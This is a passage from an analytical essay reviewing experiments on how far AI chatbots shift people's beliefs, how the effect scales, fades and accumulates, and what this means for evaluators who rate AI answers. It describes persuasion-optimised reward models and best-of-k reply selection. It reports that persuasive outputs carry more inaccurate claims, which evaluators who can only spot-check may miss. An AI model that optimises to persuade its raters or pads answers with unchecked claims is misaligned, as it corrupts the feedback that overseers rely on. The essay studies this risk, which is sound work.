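Participants can usually tell which way the AI is arguing, and some may report a change in belief to please the researchers. They would report more belief in a theory when the AI argues for it and less when it argues against it, which is the pattern Costello and colleagues found.

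They point to earlier research that found little sign of such behavior in online experiments. They also argue that a wish to please would have shifted the social media posts as well as the beliefs, and the posts hardly moved towards the conspiracy theories. But a participant might move a slider to please and still be unwilling to put a dubious claim in a post, which weakens this second argument.

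The experiment with truthful instructions is better evidence. If people were only agreeing with the AI out of politeness, their response should depend on which side it took, regardless of how good its arguments were. But when GPT-4o argued for the same kinds of theories with mostly accurate claims, its effect was about a third smaller. So the content of the arguments mattered, though some of the remaining effect could still be politeness.

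Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is true of the small part of the shift that lasted, but a wish to please could still explain the larger part that didn't. It is harder to explain their comparison with human persuaders that way. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI, and both argued for the same positions, so any pressure to agree should have been similar.

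Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports a study in which chatbot conversations reduced such beliefs by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. The arguments therefore seem to matter more than any trust people place in a machine because it appears neutral or well informed.

Someone who moves a survey slider to be agreeable will probably vote as before, so politeness would be a good reason to discount the results for voters. It isn't a reason to discount them for evaluators, because a rating given out of politeness still trains the reward model.

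## Whether larger or better-trained models persuade more

If today's AI systems move opinions by about 13 points in one conversation, the claim that beliefs move little depends partly on whether later systems will be much more persuasive. Developers have two main ways to improve a model. They can scale it up, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more compute (the calculation used in its initial training), or they can improve its post-training, the later stage in which they shape how it behaves. Evaluators' judgments enter during post-training, so gains from that stage bear more directly on the feedback signal than gains from size.

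### Larger models and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of whether larger models persuade more. It used written messages rather than conversations. The researchers had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues. The models ranged from small open ones, which anyone can download and modify, to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most advanced. Nearly 26,000 American adults each gave their opinion on one issue, either after reading a message of 150 to 250 words or, in the control group, after reading nothing.

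The paper's preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), gives the detailed estimates. A model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 pp. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

change in effect = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

Every tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 2.9 percentage points (1.26 × ln 10). Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion, at a tiny fraction of the cost. In direct comparisons between models, size seemed to help even less, since neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

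A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, so diminishing returns alone don't imply a ceiling. The evidence for a ceiling comes from a further analysis, in which the researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Larger models scored better, and adjusting for the score shrank the effect of size towards zero and made it statistically insignificant. Word count, readability and emotional or moral language did not reliably predict persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores, which suggested that making models larger would bring no further gains.

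This analysis is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not preregister it, and because its test, which every good model passes, can't measure differences in how well good models argue. The preprint's claim that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of single messages was also softened to "may not" in the published abstract. Nobody had trained these models to persuade, so according to the preprint, such training might raise its estimated ceiling of roughly 12 pp.

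### Larger models in conversation

Many of the same researchers then tested conversations with AI. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the British study from which Simon took his figures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran the study with several universities. Its three experiments took place between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 76,977 participants but 42,357 separate individuals, because many people took part more than once.

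The researchers told 19 AI models to argue for one of 707 political positions in each conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group chatted about topics such as cats or office work. Among 17 models with no training in persuasion, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The rise was 1.83 points among the open models, which the researchers had post-trained identically, but only 0.32 points among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The interval for that last estimate ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so it is unclear whether more compute made those models more persuasive.

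The most advanced models in the third experiment show why the pattern breaks down. Their compute figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Compute, relative to GPT-4o | Shift in opinion (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | about 12 | 9.1 |

Grok 3 used the most compute but ranked third in persuasiveness. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the older one across all the conditions of that experiment, though the two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. That gain is larger than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

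OpenAI has not described its changes in enough detail for outsiders to tell what made the newer version more persuasive. The gain may be a side effect of training for evaluators' approval, though the experiment can't test that. The experiment does show that a routine update can change a model's influence more than a very large increase in scale would, and the company may not have intended that change.

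### Training on changes of mind

The *Science* study also tried to increase persuasion deliberately. Its main method was a reward model that predicted changes in belief instead of which answer people would prefer.

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, each with the participant's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, ending after the first exchange, the second, and so on, so that the reward model could learn to judge a conversation still in progress.
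3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from a partial conversation how far the participant's opinion would finally move. It also had to predict the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped stop it from merely memorizing its examples.
4. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted 12 candidate replies each time the participant wrote something, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

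With open models, this added 2.3 pp to a baseline effect of 7.3 pp. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 to 9 pp with its parameters unchanged. That put it level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the leading commercial systems.

The companies' own models gained much less. The average was 0.63 pp on a baseline of 9.8 pp, and in the second experiment there was no gain at all. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. A simple formula shows why that would matter. If the persuasiveness of the candidate replies is normally distributed, then

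expected gain = ρ × σ × m(k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the candidate replies, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' true persuasiveness, and m(k) is how many standard deviations the best of k random draws lies above the average. The value of m is 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.87 for 20, and only 3.24 for 1,000. The gain therefore grows slowly with the number of replies, and halving σ halves it.

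Choosing the best of 12 replies finds something the model would already write about one time in 12. Full training would change the model's parameters so that such replies became typical and the next set of drafts varied around a higher average, and it could repeat this step thousands of times. Hackenburg and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound for another reason. All the candidates in a conversation came from the same instructions, so the reward model could choose between two lists of facts, for example, but not between a list of facts and a story.

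The gains from stronger optimization might still be disappointing, because a chatbot trained hard against this reward model would probably learn to give replies that score well without convincing anyone (Goodhart's law). Full training would probably yield more than 2.3 pp on open models, but we can't estimate how much more from an experiment that only filtered replies.

The researchers also trained the open models to copy 9,270 of the most successful conversations, which added a statistically insignificant 0.26 pp. One possible reason is that conversations often succeed because of the participant, who may already have been wavering, so the successful ones include many in which the model was no more persuasive than usual. The reward model avoided much of this noise because it could compare replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation.

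### More claims, more persuasion

In every persuasive conversation, the researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen at length before arguing, as in the deep canvassing used in the Miami doorstep conversations.

The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, especially new ones. It moved opinion by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. The deep canvassing result doesn't show that the Miami method is ineffective when people use it, because people may find a patient listener less convincing when it is a machine.

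The researchers then measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They counted the claims with GPT-4o, whose counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 pp in persuasion. Information density also accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all the study's conditions, and 75% among the companies' models.

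The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's effect. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, this should have raised their persuasive effect by about 0.35 pp, but the effect rose by 2.3 pp. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as better-chosen facts or replies that answered the participant more directly. The study doesn't identify the cause.

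### An AI held to human speed and length

Comparing instructions can't isolate the effect of volume, because an instruction to use evidence also changes an argument's tone and structure. The 2026 experiments against expert persuaders came closer to isolating it. Elite debaters had written replies averaging 54 words and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second.

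In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words. Models follow word limits loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. If the AI had averaged 60 words over the first half of the experiment and the debaters' average was 54, the new target would be (54 − 30) / 0.5, or 48 words. In the end the AI averaged 55 words.

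The unlimited AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 pp, but the limited AI's estimated lead was 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Both AIs held conversations of just over six exchanges, in which the limited AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims and the unlimited AI about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect and predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

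This is good evidence that volume matters, but the researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects or show why volume works. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person. People might also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items on it. This last possibility would be the most worrying for training, because an AI can lengthen a list without improving its case.

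Participants also rated the AI lower when it had to be brief and slow. They scored its arguments about 12 points lower out of 100 and reported learning about 12 points less. Their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell about half as far. Because participants were randomly assigned to the limited AI, its speed and length must have caused the lower ratings. Evaluators are often asked to judge similar things, such as how informative or well argued an answer is. If they respond as these participants did, their ratings will push an AI towards dense answers, which were also the kind that moved opinions most.

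### Knowing the person adds little

Fears about AI persuasion often concern personalization, in which an AI uses someone's data to choose its arguments. The *Science* study tested three ways of doing this. The researchers gave the AI the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and gave the reward model details such as age, education, ideology and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 pp to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no method added more than 1 pp.

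Earlier studies had too few participants to detect such a small gain reliably. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger *Science* study also found that tailoring adds little but, unlike the Argyle study, found that conversations were clearly more persuasive than single messages. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalization as conflicting and cites a study in which messages that matched a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

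The 0.43 pp is only the extra benefit of knowing about a person beforehand, because a conversation already adapts to them. Even so, it suggests that the same arguments tend to work on most people. A developer's raters would get little protection from being varied or anonymous, since an AI that knew nothing about them could still shift their ratings in the same direction.

### What persuasion costs in accuracy

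The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the *Science* conversations, after confirming on a sample that its ratings resembled those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the conditions that raised persuasion usually lowered accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (pp) | Effect on share of accurate claims (pp) |
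|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Copying successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Telling a model to use facts also made its claims less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under others. For GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, the figures were 56% and 70%.

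These patterns could mean that falsehoods persuade people, or that a persuasive AI produces falsehoods as a by-product. To test this, the researchers told one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 pp, but persuasion did not increase. Inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion anywhere in the study once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that inaccuracy rises because a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and starts using weaker ones.

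This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which an instruction to use only accurate claims cut GPT-4o's ability to promote a theory by about two-thirds. The topics probably account for most of the difference. Real evidence exists on both sides of a question like whether Britain should spend more on defence, so an AI can argue either side at length without inventing anything. A false conspiracy theory has little true evidence behind it, so an AI that must stay accurate soon runs out of arguments. The Llama test was also weak, because a 2.5 pp rise in false claims is too small to show much about how well lies work.

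Evaluators face both situations. When an AI argues for a defensible answer, optimizing it to persuade may reduce its accuracy only slightly. When its answer is wrong, the easiest way to supply supporting detail is to invent it, and this is when a developer most needs the evaluator to notice. Small errors spread across a long answer are also harder to catch than one large one. If 4 of an answer's 37 claims are false, an evaluator who has time to check only three at random will miss all the false ones about 70% of the time.

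### Is there a ceiling?

Increasing scale has produced small persuasion gains, which shrink with each added unit of compute. But in the conversation data, the gains don't stop at any point. Hackenburg and colleagues modeled persuasion against the logarithm of compute with both a straight line and a flexible curve, and the curve predicted no better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also shows persuasion increasing with compute across 17 models, but its chart seems to use the same data and so not to be independent confirmation.

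Separate studies suggest that models still differ in how persuasive they are. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were markedly more persuasive, especially those that reason at length before answering. Less capable models sometimes hardened people's original views. However, that comparison doesn't separate capability from post-training. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the least persuasive, much as Grok 3 had trailed smaller models a year earlier. Companies' training choices evidently still make some models more persuasive than others of the same generation.

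The *Science* study gives the best estimate of what existing methods can do together. It used a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, instructions, personalization and post-training would persuade most, then measured the actual results of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. To keep the test fair, each prediction used data that excluded that conversation. The average shift was 15.9 pp, against 9.4 pp for all conversations, and 26.1 pp among people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

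The newer models in the 2026 experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced shifts of about 13 or 14 pp when told to argue from evidence. That is no higher than the earlier study's 15.9 pp, but the two figures aren't comparable enough to show a plateau. The later study used different samples of people and ten positions that debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well.

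Adding claims probably persuades people only up to a point. By the straight-line estimate of 0.30 pp per claim, cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced its effect by 7.5 pp, but the effect fell by only 4.2 pp. Later claims seem to add less than earlier ones, and a person can read only so much in 14 minutes. The scale also limits the measured shift, since someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can't move up by more than 20 points. That is one reason the shift is larger among opponents, and why an average over everyone understates how far an AI can move them.

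A ceiling on how far AI can shift political opinions would also not apply to every judgment. The *International AI Safety Report* lists an experiment on trivia questions in which AI shifted people's beliefs by 17 percentage points and human persuaders shifted them by 9. An evaluator checking an unfamiliar fact is in much the same position as these participants.

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories, including Mercier's, that people have hard psychological limits on how far they can be persuaded. To find such a limit, researchers would have to train a leading model directly on belief change, over many rounds, until its effect stopped growing. None of these studies did that. The AISI does not share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train a more persuasive model. A company with a popular chatbot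 can collect a rougher version of the same data from conversations that users have marked with a thumbs up or down.

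## How fast the effect fades

The second step of the optimist argument is that a change of opinion soon wears off. Researchers test this by contacting participants again, weeks or months after the conversation, and repeating the questions. Retention is the share of the effect that they still find:

retention at time t = effect at time t / immediate effect

Both effects are differences from a control group. The comparison matters especially in a follow-up because opinions also change for other reasons. Suppose a conversation raises support for a policy by 10 points, and a scandal then lowers everyone's support by 6. Three months later, the people who had the conversation are only 4 points above where they started, but if they are still 10 points above the control group, retention is 100%.

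Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate effect, and both are uncertain, so it is unreliable when the immediate effect is small. It can also make real persuasion look shorter-lived than it is. If a conversation moves answers by 10 points, but 4 of those come from participants trying to please the researchers, the real change is 6 points. If 3 points remain a month later, retention is 30%, although half of the real change has survived.

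### What the follow-ups found

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, contacted participants again ten days and two months after their conversations. Lin and colleagues followed up about a month after their American election experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up in both the British policy study and the 2026 comparison of AI with expert persuaders.

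| Persuader and subject | Time since the conversation | Immediate effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British policy | 1 month | about 9 pp | 36–42% |
| AI arguing for Trump or Harris | about 1 month | 2–4 points | about a third |
| GPT-4 Turbo against a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 16.8 points | no measurable loss |
| Several AIs on British policy | 5–10 months | 12.9 pp | 14% |
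| Human persuaders on the same policies | 5–10 months | 7.3 pp | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| AI asking for donations | about 4.5 months | 21.3 pence of £1 | none detected |
| Canvassers asking for donations | about 4.5 months | 6.6 pence of £1 | none detected |

In the first British study, participants kept 36% of the effect of their first conversation and 42% of the effect of their second, or between 3 and 4 of the original 9 points. The Texas television ads had lost their whole effect within a week.

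The election result is less precise because the immediate effect was so small. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that conversations moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points, and that roughly a third of that shift persisted. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a shift of almost 4 points for Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot, and 2.3 points for Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris one. A third of either shift is about one point. Lin and colleagues ran simulations to support their method of estimating persistence, but an effect of about one point is hard to measure precisely with any method.

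### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up so far of conversations with AI, inviting back everyone whom an AI or a person had tried to persuade. Of the 4,055 participants in the three policy experiments, 2,782 (69%) rated the same positions again. The median time since the conversation was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the one with canvassers.

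Among the people who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 pp but was still statistically significant.

The data can't show that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion. If the human persuaders had, like the AI, retained 14% of their effect, about 1 pp would have remained, which is well inside the interval for their remaining effect. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did.

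Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that an AI's persuasive effects fade faster than a person's, which surprised them a little. Psychologists have found that a change of mind tends to fade sooner when people haven't thought the arguments through. An AI's long, instant replies leave less time to think of objections than a person's shorter, slower ones, so its effects might have been expected to fade faster.

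The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they analyzed it with the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less freedom to choose a favorable analysis. Nearly a third of participants didn't return, but return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and with a human, and the AI's lead remained after adjustments for uneven dropout.

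In the donation experiment, the researchers later gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they wanted to give to Save the Children. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The top of that interval is about a third of the original lead, so the experiment doesn't rule out some lasting difference. This follow-up tested whether the conversation had made people more generous towards the charity in general. The later loss of interest did not reverse the original gifts.

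### From retention to a half-life

The simplest model of fading is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size in every equal period. The half-life h is the time it takes to lose half:

retention = 2^(−t/h), so h = t × ln 2 / (−ln retention)

If the effect decays exponentially and 40% of it remains after one month, its half-life is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 months, or about three weeks. If 14% remains after ten months, the half-life is 10 × 0.693 / 1.966, or about 3.5 months.

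No single half-life fits both results. With a half-life of three weeks, only about 0.01% of the effect would remain after ten months, or roughly a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points. With a half-life of 3.5 months, 82% would remain after one month, about twice what the first British study found. Measurement error can't explain the mismatch either, because even the low end of the ten-month effect's interval implies a half-life of about two months, which would still leave 71% after one month.

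The results fit together if an effect fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards. A drop from 40% at one month to 14% at ten months implies a half-life of about six months over that period. Fading could slow this way if people forget at different rates. After a month, most of the opinions that revert quickly have already done so, and the remaining average effect comes mainly from people whose opinions revert slowly.

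The weighting rule from the campaign studies offers another explanation. In that rule, k is the amount of information behind a person's old view and m is the amount they credit to the message. Suppose that afterwards a further amount n reaches everyone, in the control group as well, and on average supports the person's old view. Then

retention = (k + m) / (k + m + n)

If k = 7 and m = 3, the conversation has a weight of 0.3, as in the conspiracy experiments. If new information then arrives at 15 units a month, retention is 10/25, or 40%, after one month and 10/160, or about 6%, after ten. Six percent of 12.9 points is 0.8, which lies inside the interval from 0.4 to 3.3. I chose the rate of 15 to match the one-month result, so only the ten-month result is a test, and the wide interval makes it a lenient one. On this account, the effect shrinks because people keep learning other things about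 the subject, rather than because time passes.

These explanations make different predictions about how much of the effect remains after several years. If some people change their minds for good, the share that remains should level off above zero, whereas under the weighting rule it keeps falling for as long as new information arrives. No follow-up has run long enough to show which prediction is right.

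### What the gaps between measurements hide

Combining the two British studies is risky because they differed in more than the length of the follow-up. The first follow-up covered only GPT-4o, under varied instructions, whereas the 2026 study added newer models and had every AI argue from facts. Participants in the later study could also take part in several sessions, and the news between conversation and follow-up was different. Any of these differences could change how much of the effect lasts. Reliably measuring how the effect fades over time would require one experiment that contacted separate, randomly chosen groups after a day, a week, a month and a year. The groups would need to be separate because answering the same questions again may help people remember their new opinion.

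The most important gap for evaluators is that none of the follow-ups on policy or candidates covers the first weeks. An effect that dropped to 40% of its initial size overnight and stayed there would look the same after a month as one that declined smoothly with a half-life of three weeks. The difference matters for someone who rates AI answers every working day. With the smooth decline, about 97% of Monday's shift would remain on Tuesday and about 80% a week later. After an overnight drop, 40% would remain on both days. The second premise of the optimist argument is sound for policy opinions over many months, but an evaluator may spend only a few weeks on a project.

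### Why conspiracy beliefs stayed down

Unlike the other effects, the drop in conspiracy belief showed little sign of fading over two months. In the first experiment of the 2024 study, the AI lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did. Belief had changed by only 0.6 points ten days later and by 0.03 after two months (interval −2.2 to 2.3). Even a 2.3-point rebound would be only about a seventh of the original effect. If the effect had faded as quickly as the one on British policy opinions, with a half-life of three weeks, fewer than 3 of the 16.8 points would have remained after two months.

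The effect may have lasted because the AI answered the specific evidence behind each belief. Participants first wrote down their theory and what had convinced them of it. The researchers passed this text to the AI, which responded in a conversation that averaged a little over eight minutes. If someone's belief depended on one supposed anomaly in the official account and the AI explained it, they don't regain that evidence just because two months have passed. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of these conversations on 1,297 participants, varying their main features. The effect held up in most versions, so it doesn't seem to depend on a particular style of conversation.

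But facts alone can't explain the difference, because the AIs in the 2026 policy experiments also argued from facts, and about 86% of their effect disappeared. The kind of question probably matters too. Whether the moon landings happened has a true answer, and one good rebuttal can settle it for someone. Opinions on a policy also depend on values and many competing considerations. New facts may shift an opinion for a while, but the person's values and other reasons remain.

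People may also hear few arguments for their old theory after the conversation, in which case n in the formula above would be close to zero and retention close to 100%. Anyone who looks up a decades-old conspiracy theory will mostly find material that agrees with the AI's rebuttal, whereas arguments about taxes and immigration are in the news every day. Political conspiracy theories would be a good test, since believers probably keep hearing the case for them. Costello and colleagues found that, right after the conversation, the AI had lowered belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 election by 10.6 points and in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8. If belief in these theories later rebounded while belief in older ones did not, that would support this explanation.

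If persuasion wears off mainly because of what people learn later, whether a mistaken belief fades depends on how easily they come across the truth. An evaluator whom an AI has misled about immigration policy will soon hear the other side, but one misled about how an obscure software library handles errors may never come across a correction. The false belief would then last, as the conspiracy participants' more accurate beliefs did.

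### Could the analysis have produced the result?

A higher return rate among people who stayed persuaded can't explain why the effect lasted. Only 14% of participants missed the follow-up, and when Costello and colleagues recalculated the result as if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect was still 12.7 points, about three-quarters of its initial size.

The study excluded people who rated their theory below 50 out of 100. When researchers select people for high scores, those scores tend to fall at the next measurement even without any intervention, because some were high by chance. This can't have produced the effect, since the same rule applied to the control group, whose belief fell by only about 1% during the experiment.

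In the correction that followed the expression of concern, Costello and colleagues reapplied the screening rules to the main analysis, but for persistence they kept the original restrictions on who counted in the follow-up. The corrected results therefore don't show whether the two-month finding would hold under different rules. Other researchers can now check, because the public files include the ratings from both follow-ups. Those ratings cover only the first experiment, so the study's evidence for durability comes from fewer people than its evidence for the immediate effect.

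Replications also found an immediate fall in belief, which makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke of one sample or one model. ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, reports a preregistered experiment with 1,224 adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief substantially compared with two control conditions, and it improved attitudes towards Jews among people whose views had been unfavorable. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* also found a reduction in a preregistered experiment with 955 people.

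### Moral views, humility and judgment

Few researchers have tested how long AI persuasion lasts on anything other than opinions about policies, candidates or theories. Of the things they have tested, a person's moral outlook is probably the closest to an evaluator's standards. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants talked with an AI that favored either deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, or utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences.

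Two weeks later, the shift towards deontology had weakened, but participants still leaned clearly more that way than at the start. The shift towards utilitarianism had not changed significantly. The researchers take this as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments and were not just going along with the AI. But the analysis was exploratory, compared people with their own earlier answers, and covered only about 60 people in each group. With groups this small, the lack of significant fading in the utilitarian group doesn't show that its views lasted better than the deontological group's.

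The same caution applies to a larger study of intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's own beliefs may be wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) had 400 participants and reports that 102% of the effect remained after 14 days, but the interval around the change includes a loss of about half the effect. A half-life of three weeks would leave about 66% after two weeks, so the result is compatible with both no fading and the rate seen for British policy opinions.

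A person's opinion can also stay corrected without their judgment improving. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they sorted true from false information before, during and after getting help from an AI. Their accuracy rose sharply with its help. On new items they judged alone straight afterwards, it fell by 7.7 percentage points a week, compared with 3.5 points a week on the items they judged before the AI's help. The researchers attribute the steeper decline at least partly to short-term dependence on the AI or to mental fatigue. If evaluators react the same way, checking answers with an AI's help could make them worse at checking alone, even after they forget everything the AI argued.

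## Repeated exposure and persuasion outside experiments

Most of the effect of one conversation with an AI fades within a few months. But many people now use chatbots every day, and an evaluator on a long project may read hundreds of answers from the same AI each week. If each new exposure comes before the last one has worn off, small effects could build up into a large one, and fading would protect evaluators less than the follow-up studies suggest.

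### How small effects could add up

The simplest model assumes that every exposure adds the same amount, d, and that a share r of the total survives until the next exposure. The total is d after one exposure, d + rd after two, and d + rd + r²d after three. In general,

total after n exposures = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Because r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d / (1 − r). At that level, each exposure adds as much as the person loses before the next one.

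The table applies the model to the first British study, in which a conversation moved opinion by about 9 percentage points and about 40% of that effect remained a month later. It assumes exponential decay between the two measurements.

| One conversation every | Share surviving until the next | Total settles at | With d = 9 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 40% | 1.7d | 15 pp |
| Week | 81% | 5.2d | 47 pp |
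| Day | 97% | 34d | 303 pp |

The last row is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, and even the weekly figure would move someone from the middle almost to the end. At least one of the model's assumptions must therefore be badly wrong when exposures are frequent.

The model also has an error in the opposite direction, which makes its estimate too low. Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, and the slow part accumulates for longer. The results at one month and at five to ten months are consistent with each other if about 45% of an effect has a half-life of six months and the rest disappears within weeks. The effect of monthly conversations would then reach 3.6d within a year and level off at about 4.7d, instead of 1.7d. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies that differed in several ways, but it shows that the share of an effect remaining after a month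 isn't enough to work out how much would accumulate over years.

### Why the real total is smaller

Under the weighting rule from the campaign studies, a message moves someone only part of the way towards its position, so the shifts get smaller as the person gets closer. Someone who starts 50 points away and covers 30% of the remaining distance each time would move 15 points, then 10.5, then about 7. The shifts shrink faster if the AI repeats itself, because people learn little from hearing a fact a second time.

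People also hear from other sources. Suppose the AI's arguments add M units of information a month, and everything else the person hears about the subject adds n units that support the old view. Over time, the person's view settles at a fixed fraction of the distance between the old view and the AI's position:

fraction = M / (M + n)

In the earlier illustration of fading, a conversation supplied 3 units and other sources supplied 15 units a month. One conversation a month would then move the person 3/18 of the way, or 17%. That is less than the 30% that the first conversation achieved on the day, so the effects wouldn't accumulate. Weekly conversations would supply about 13 units a month and move the person 46% of the way. That is about one and a half times the effect of the first conversation, whereas the simpler model predicted more than five times.

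On this account, the long-run effect depends mostly on the AI's share of what a person hears about a subject, and very little on the strength of any one message. That share is small for a voter who follows the news about taxes. It is close to 1 for someone who learns about a subject almost entirely from one AI, and even weak messages would eventually bring that person's view close to the AI's. A single good rebuttal can also have a large effect. In the conspiracy experiments, one correction lowered belief below its starting level.

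People may also tire of an AI that keeps returning to the same theme, or begin to distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of distrust in a preregistered experiment in which 2,144 Americans each had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the AI was biased against their party. Transcripts show that these participants pushed back more. The warning reduced persuasion by 28%, so distrust slows the accumulation of persuasion but does not stop it.

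Without a warning, people may resist an AI less than they would resist a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a human, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. In pilot studies, people said an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

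This conflicts with the study that Dolan reported, in which the partner's supposed identity made little difference to conspiracy beliefs. The subject may explain the difference, since someone defending a conspiracy theory has specific evidence to argue about, while a preference about exercise is easier to give up. If Tomaino is right, knowing that a machine wrote an answer may make an evaluator slightly easier to persuade, at least on questions of taste.

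### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

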